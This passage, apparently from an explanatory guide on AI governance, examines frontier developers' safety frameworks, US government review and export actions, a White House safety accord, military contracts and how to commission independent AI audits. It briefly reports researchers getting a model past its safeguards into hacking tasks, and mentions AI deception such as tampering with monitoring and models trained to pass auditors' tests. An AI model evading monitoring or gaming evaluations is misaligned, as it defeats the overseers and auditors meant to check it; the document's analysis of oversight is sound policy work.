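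A company could defend this arrangement by pointing out that lawyers will not want an ambitious research policy to lead to fines, and that companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if every one became enforceable. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents and explains the difference fairly openly. Its legal framework is meant to meet baseline requirements, and the Preparedness Framework can go further.

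Even so, the public can easily mistake one document for the other. A company can advertise its strict voluntary policy while answering to the state for a looser legal document. The best way to check for this is to list the promises in the voluntary policy and look for each one in the legal document. If a promise is missing there, the company can drop it with much less legal risk, although SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

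### Do strict thresholds make companies deny dangerous capabilities?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has defended the change. Under the old rules, he said, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). If a model crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down at ruinous cost while its competitors kept building, and the people judging the test results knew this. Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

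This argument is serious because a company that convinces itself of a false "no" misleads everyone who relies on its findings, including regulators and its own board. A softer rule might be safer than a strict one if it leads the company to report honest results.

If Karnofsky is right, companies with strict thresholds should be reluctant to admit that a model has reached one. The record since 2025 only partly supports this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model required them, as Williams and colleagues note. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence. In both cases the company erred on the side of admitting the capability, but doing so was manageable because it led to safeguards that the company was able to put in place. OpenAI did less of the demanding part, the misalignment safeguards,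 by reinterpreting the clause.

A better test came in August 2026, when OpenAI had a lot to lose by admitting the capability. Its framework has a stricter rule for models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI made the announcement the day after reaching its conclusion, whereas Karnofsky's argument would lead one to expect a denial, or at least a long delay.

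However, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 18 August it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These pauses were real sacrifices. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

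OpenAI can argue that it complied. Read literally, the rule requires the company to halt development only until it has specified the safeguards, so it can lift the halt by writing a document. OpenAI listed stricter controls in its 7 August announcement, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they met a Critical standard.

There is also a dispute about whether the admission came late. In July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model already in internal use at OpenAI appeared to have met the Critical criteria, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. If the critics were right, the pressure Karnofsky describes may have delayed the admission.

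So the pressure probably exists and grows with how much a company stands to lose by an admission, but it doesn't always determine the outcome. It also seems to distort how companies interpret a rule's consequences at least as much as how they interpret test results. Removing the pause from a framework doesn't address the distorted interpretation of consequences.

Karnofsky's remedy also doesn't follow from his diagnosis. If the threshold gave Anthropic a reason to misread its own tests, the company could have kept the threshold and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed it. That would have addressed Karnofsky's concern about the honesty of the tests, though not Kaplan's concern that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors.

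Readers can test Karnofsky's argument against Anthropic's system cards. If the old policy discouraged candour, Anthropic should acknowledge dangerous capabilities earlier, and on weaker evidence, in the cards published since February 2026 than in those before. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases shows that a company can stop without a rule requiring it to. But when a pause is optional, outsiders have no standard for judging whether it should have started sooner or lasted longer.

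### Rules that depend on competitors

Kaplan's concern about competitors appears in many frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, looked at the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six consider a model's marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI models or the company's own previous model. If the baseline is a competitor's model, a company may be able to lower its safeguards because the competitor has weaker ones.

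Companies in other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor has killed more people.

Three of the companies added or broadened these clauses when they revised their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. In October 2024 it adopted the broader clause described above. OpenAI added a clause in its second framework. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and removed the clause's broadest sentence that September, but kept the option of adjusting security if comparable public models have weaker security.

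OpenAI's version has the most conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, judge that lowering them would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sometimes sound. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, extra safeguards on yours will annoy honest users without stopping the attack. This holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three, especially the last, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone. The reasoning fails altogether for accidents such as bad medical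 advice, where the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models.

A company also struggles to establish the facts, because it has to know what a competitor's model can do and how good its safeguards are. Anthropic had trouble establishing the capabilities of even its own Claude Opus 4, and competitors keep many of their safeguards secret.

Even a company that gets all this right can contribute to a large increase in risk. In an invented example, five companies have equally capable models, each with a 0.20% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total is about 1% per year, since chances this small can simply be added. Company A then weakens its safeguards, which doubles its own figure to 0.40%. The other four have clauses like OpenAI's, and one after another they lower their safeguards too, but they stop at 0.35% to remain safer than A.

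| Step | That company's risk | Added to the total | New total | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20% each | – | 1.00% | – |
| A weakens its safeguards | 0.40% | 0.20 points | 1.20% | 20% |
| B follows | 0.35% | 0.15 points | 1.35% | 12.5% |
| C follows | 0.35% | 0.15 points | 1.50% | 11% |
| D follows | 0.35% | 0.15 points | 1.65% | 10% |
| E follows | 0.35% | 0.15 points | 1.80% | 9% |

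Companies B to E can each truthfully say that it added only 0.15 percentage points and remained safer than A. But together they caused three quarters of the 80% rise in the total. Each step also looks smaller than the one before, because each company measures its own step against a total that others have already raised. If another company then weakens its safeguards further, the next round starts from 1.80%.

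Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it is especially likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A fixed baseline would help. If company E had to compare the total after its change with the original 1%, it would see an increase of 80%, not 9%.

Anyone checking one of these clauses should first look for the announcement. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a competitor and doesn't say so, it has broken its own rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act, and outsiders could also have checked whether it did.

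Meta's clause is much harder to check because the comparison is part of the threshold. A Meta model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had this rule and equally dangerous models, each could argue that the catastrophe would occur anyway with the other's model, and neither model would count as critical.

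## Judging voluntary pacts and confidential arrangements with government

A company that writes its own safety framework can change it alone, but rules agreed with a government should be harder to change because officials can object. In 2026 the US government became involved in frontier developers' decisions by asking for early access to models, signing a pact with six companies and negotiating over military use. Officials could question the companies and sometimes punish them, but the public mostly couldn't tell what the officials asked, what they learned or why they were satisfied.

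Government involvement also adds a second decision-maker. An official who can delay a model or choose its first users makes decisions that affect other people, so they too need to answer to a forum, such as a court or a congressional committee. The five questions therefore apply to the government as well as the company.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration shelved it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*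 (2026). Neither version made the review mandatory, as Just Security noted in an article on what the order got right.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Developers can also ask about a model still under development, but the order doesn't address what they do with it internally in the meantime.

The order is fairly clear about who decides. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The evidence could be good too, since the government could test the model itself, whereas California and New York get the company's own summary. The rules are harder to judge. The threshold comes from a classified process that measures how good models are at hacking, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as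 appropriate". A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might not be covered.

On paper, a developer that declines to take part faces no consequence. According to another article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so neither developers nor the public can use it to challenge an unfair or careless assessment.

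### The framework that the White House kept private

The administration finished its AI framework in early August and went over it with invited companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, which left everyone else to guess what it said, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described high-security storage for the models, limits on employees' access during the 30 days and detailed logs of who had used the models. These are sensible precautions against theft, but the review would involve various officials instead of a single office, which recreates Thompson's problem of many hands inside the government.

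Only the companies under review, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see the details of the rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Small developers therefore can't prepare for a review, and journalists can't check whether a company met its terms.

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but they wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture the regulator.

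The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, or whether a developer in the scheme could still share a model with a foreign government.

### How Anthropic had to withdraw two models

The government had already shown that it could act without a framework. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

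Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

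Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government didn't publicly disclose a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

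The June executive order's clause against a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" didn't help Anthropic. It states only that one section of the order doesn't authorise such a requirement, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Defense One therefore overstated the protection when it reported that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing.

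The government lifted the restriction after nineteen days. In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. The Commerce Department explains many of its export restrictions publicly, but it negotiated this agreement in private, so the next company facing a restriction will have little to guide it.

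Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). But a White House official later told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This denial leaves the first of the five questions unanswered, and no official has to defend the approval of GPT-5.6 if none gave it.

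The Center for American Progress, which leans left, argues that these steps amount to an informal licensing system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) agrees and thinks this is worse than formal licensing, because companies can't trace or dispute the decisions. Cato also infers that companies refusing the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The evidence for that is weaker, because when the controls were imposed, Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department and the framework didn't exist yet. Still, an anonymous official said the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us", so a failure to cooperate seems to have played some part.

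The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a model that the public is using. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the restriction would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened Anthropic's suspension, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have contested it and Congress could have checked it.

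### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a short safety pact. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

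The text calls for four layers of control at each company. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

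This is a reasonable design, and banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it could apply to models the public has never seen, which the June order barely covers.

The accord's audit standard is weak because each company decides what its own controls are meant to do. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring an outside auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a developer designed its monitoring system to check one in every thousand actions by its internal agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the system was working as intended, even though nearly all actions went unchecked. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but they would still be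 writing their own rules, jointly.

The auditor reports to the company's board committee. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

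The closest thing the accord has to an enforcer is the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification of problems or inadequate fixes, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week.

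So the task force can demand answers, and after June no company can assume that the threat is empty. Such a threat may work better than a small fine. But companies don't know what would trigger it, and the public wouldn't know if officials quietly let a favoured company off. The task force isn't neutral either. Its members include the defense secretary, as Semafor's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported, and his department buys from the industry.

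### What the December deadlines add

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, and the White House posted them on X. The commitments in the first two columns below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop anything |
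| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who judges whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether anyone outside learns what it concluded |

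Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, because outsiders can now see if a company misses a deadline. On 1 January a reporter can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, the date of the contract and the scope of the work. But a company could meet this deadline by hiring a firm that has never examined an AI model.

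Paktechstan, a small technology news site, adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, reporters should insist on separate answers from each company, because a joint statement could hide the fact that one of them has fallen behind.

### Military contracts

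A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how a contract can decide a safety question. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

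Neither side of the dispute was answering to the public. Anthropic, a private company, set its limits by its own judgement, and one can reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army uses its tools. That argument depends on someone outside the department being able to find out how it uses them. Journalists and independent researchers can't do that on a classified network, so the task falls to congressional committees and inspectors general with security clearance. They would need to know what the contract permits to spot a breach.

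Competition can also undermine the terms. If one supplier refuses a use and another accepts it, the department can switch suppliers. Refusing still has a point, because Thompson's reply to "someone else would have" applies here too. Anthropic's refusal brought the disagreement into public view, but Anthropic couldn't control what the department then did with another company's model.

The supply-chain label did at least reach a court. According to the Atlantic Council, in March the Pentagon formally applied the label, which the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the resulting litigation was still open in July. A court can make the government give reasons and can overturn the decision, which makes it a stronger forum than anything in the accord. But litigation is slow, and a ruling on whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully wouldn't settle what the military may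 do with OpenAI's models.

The Center for American Progress connects this dispute with the events of June, saying it is "certain" that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. This is plausible, but the think tank offers no evidence from inside OpenAI. Even without such evidence, a company may accept unwritten terms because it has seen what happened to a competitor. That possibility is enough reason for an investigator to look beyond the written contract, which won't record the pressure, and they should also examine what the government did to other companies shortly before the signing.

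### Good reasons for secrecy, and what to publish anyway

Security justifies some of this secrecy, just as it justifies some secrecy within companies. Secrecy also protects the government's tests, since a developer that knew the questions in a classified hacking test could train its model to do well or badly on them. Confidentiality can also encourage companies to be candid. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used to punish them, so it doesn't want the thresholds for review to depend on what companies volunteer.

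Voluntary terms are also quick to set up. The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a framework, and the companies accepted the accord without waiting for Congress. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the secrecy but grants that security review before release is reasonable in principle.

The claim that voluntary terms are a step towards law is harder to assess. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law, and trying them out for a few months could help Congress, which has bills of its own. But a pact can also make a law look unnecessary. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. An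 expiry date would help show whether the pact is a step towards law or a substitute for it.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the rules themselves. The government could publish which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be before it restricts a model, how much notice it gives and how a company can appeal. It could also name its trusted partners or explain how it chooses them. An attacker couldn't learn how to break anything from this information. Once a company has fixed a flaw, the government can usually explain the flaw too, as security researchers often do with ordinary software.

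The signatories of the accord could publish the auditor, scope and completion date of each audit, and the number of serious findings still unresolved. For a military contract, the parties could release the full clause on permitted uses, say who interprets it and report each year how many exceptions they allowed, without disclosing the missions. Publishing only the reassuring sentences from the clause would be worse than publishing nothing, because the exceptions are usually elsewhere in it.

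### A checklist for any such pact

1. Get the full text. If only a press release or a leak is available, treat every term you haven't read as unknown.
2. Find the person who decides on each side.
3. Underline the soft words. "Will aim", "as appropriate" and "as intended" each leave somebody free to decide later what the promise meant.
4. Ask who can change, waive or end the terms, and whether they have to announce it.
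5. Find out what the officials look at. Testing a model is much better than reading the company's summary of its own tests.
6. Check whether the pact covers internal use or starts only when the model leaves the company.
7. Look for whoever supervises the officials. It should be a court, committee or inspector general that is entitled to see the secret parts.
8. Write down what happens after a breach. If the only answer is that the government would be angry, look up what it did last time, and don't assume it would treat every company alike.
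9. Ask what the public will receive, by what date and who can cut it.
10. List who stayed out. A rule that binds six companies doesn't restrain a seventh.
11. Put the deadlines in a calendar and ask for proof the next morning. A signed contract proves that the company hired an auditor, but only a finished report shows that the auditor did the work.

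## Commissioning an independent audit: standard, scope, auditor and evidence

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but they could call very different kinds of work an audit. One company could pay a firm to test a single chatbot for a fortnight, while another could open its records to investigators for a year. Whoever commissions the audit (a board committee, a regulator, an insurer or a big customer) has to decide which claim to check, what standard to use, how broad the scope should be and what access the auditor will have. They also have to decide who picks and pays the auditor, and what the auditor must publish.

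### Four kinds of check

Most outside work on frontier models has been model evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, describes third-party assessment mainly as a way to confirm claims about a model's critical capabilities and the measures that limit them. An evaluation can show that a model is good at hacking, but not what the company did after finding out.

A compliance review examines whether a company followed its own rules, and a full one draws on decision records, test logs and staff interviews. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues cite Homewood and colleagues (2025) and find little evidence that outside checks yet cover compliance with safety frameworks.

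Internal audit is a team inside the company that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and banks normally have one. Its main advantage is that it can examine sensitive systems all year round. Gomez and colleagues point out that some findings become outdated faster than others. Tests of a model's behaviour are soon outdated because people keep inventing ways round its safeguards, while a finding about who may approve a release can hold for much longer. They favour a mixed team, with a chief audit executive employed by the company and outside specialists hired as needed. Such a team could have spotted the February change to the invented model Heron within days. But the company employs the team's leader, and the team's reports usually aren't shared outside the company.

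A full audit combines the other kinds and adds independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They think internal audit is too dependent on the company to count. Some of the authors have an interest in the idea because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and would presumably do some of these audits, though the paper is fairly frank about the idea's problems.

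### The claim and the standard

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "An employee reviewed every change that AI agents made to our training code," which a single unreviewed change would disprove. An auditor can't test "Our safeguards are robust" without a definition of "robust." Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders have done little verification partly because companies have rarely made claims specific enough to test.

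Most companies' own safety frameworks are poor standards for an audit, though they are the obvious choice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on risk management and gave the best, Anthropic's, 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would reach only 54%. The commitments were often so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them.

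The commissioner should attach the version of the framework in force and agree in writing how to interpret any doubtful clause before the auditor sees any evidence. Otherwise the auditor will be tempted to ask the company what a vague commitment meant, and by then the company may know which meaning it needs, as OpenAI did in the dispute over its "ambiguous" clause. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice from science called pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before knowing the results. They also concede that no accepted set of criteria exists for auditing frontier AI, so for now each commissioner has to assemble one from laws, industry practice, the company's promises and expert advice.

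### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the ratio is 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law only requires employers to publish the ratio and sets no minimum.

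For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. They found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but couldn't tell how many of those were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. The same software can therefore be covered at one employer and exempt at another, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A missing report could mean that the employer had no such tool, had an exempt one, was ignoring the law, or had done the audit and chosen not to publish it. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

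Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad ratios also had a good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more than the penalty for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Enforcement didn't make up for the law's weaknesses. The responsible city department relied on complaints, and job seekers rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a review published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, as DLA Piper's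 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported. Among 32 companies, the city had found one potential violation and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). So at least some of the silence was probably non-compliance that a more determined inspector could find.

If an audit rule covers only "significant" models or "material" changes and lets the developer interpret those words, the developer can decide whether the rule applies. The commissioner should name the models and dates, and should require a written statement from any company that thinks it is exempt, so that a company that neither undergoes the audit nor files a statement is in breach.

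### Scope and access

A company that chooses what to have audited will probably offer its best-known product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess what they examined correctly and still misjudge the company, and they describe several ways this happens. The company may run riskier models internally than the one it shows the auditor. It may change a filter or connect a new tool after the tests. Two components that are each safe may be dangerous together. The public product may be well defended while a thief can steal the model from a poorly guarded research server.

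They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed. The scope should also cover every relevant kind of harm. An audit limited to California's and New York's laws, for example, would miss emotional dependence on chatbots and similar social harms, which those laws leave out.

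How much access the auditor needs depends on how sure the commissioner wants to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor works with | Rough time and cost | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Practice may differ from the documents; there may be systems the auditor never heard of |
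| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of several systems; decision records, incident history and interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; deliberate fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
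| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as loose guesses, but even a $1 million audit costs little compared with training a frontier model.

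The assurance levels describe how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, which is easily confused with how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A clean result at AAL-1 means only that the auditors found nothing alarming in a few weeks of testing, while taking most of the company's statements on trust. A company that advertises such a result should have to state the level beside it.

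AAL-2 would be a sensible minimum for the accountability gap that matters most here, an undisclosed decision about internal use. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly reads what the company wrote, and nobody wrote down a risk assessment for Heron's new powers. At AAL-2 the auditor can ask for the change tickets, but might miss the right one if they only sample them.

Some access is too sensitive to grant under an ordinary contract, so the auditor may have to work on the company's premises or devices. But the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, because hiding a document doesn't improve the result.

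### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

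Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit such audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half and changed the system for those plants in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
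- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeats backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

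Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The ordinary auditors' readings had been on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the backchecks, and the reform closed between 50% and 70% of that difference. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

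Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. Since the auditors were the same, this is strong evidence that the rules caused the more honest reporting.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks are less effective if the plant can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Only a fraction of the readings need to be checked. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

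Factories differ from AI companies in two important ways. There is an agreed way to measure sulphur dioxide, so a second team can repeat the reading, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. The factories also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. Even so, a second firm can repeat much of an AI audit by rerunning a sample of the tests, recounting the entries in a log or interviewing the same employees again.

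Stan reported that the companies in the accord will hire their own auditors, as firms in Gujarat did before the experiment. Some auditors are uneasy about this too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by a working auditor, argues that careful firms need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers represent firms that sell audits and would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. But the prices in Gujarat suggest that they are right about the undercutting.

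Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, that audit firms shouldn't depend on one client for much of their income, and that people should wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. These rules are sound, but Gujarat had sound rules too, and its experience suggests that the choice of auditor and the source of the money matter more. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry-wide levy could pay instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on such models but don't yet recommend one because there is so little evidence.

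A commissioner needn't wait for that research. The independent directors could draw the auditor by lot from a short list of qualified firms and pay a fixed fee in advance into an account that managers can't touch. But if only a handful of firms qualify, each could expect to audit the same company again soon and might go easy on it. A lottery could also pick a firm that knows nothing about biological weapons, although the firm can hire specialists for that part of the audit.

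An audit also depends on someone using the power to commission it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It would be better to require a review by default and make the trust explain any decision to skip one.

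### What the report must say

Readers of an audit report need to know the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and anything the auditor couldn't see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

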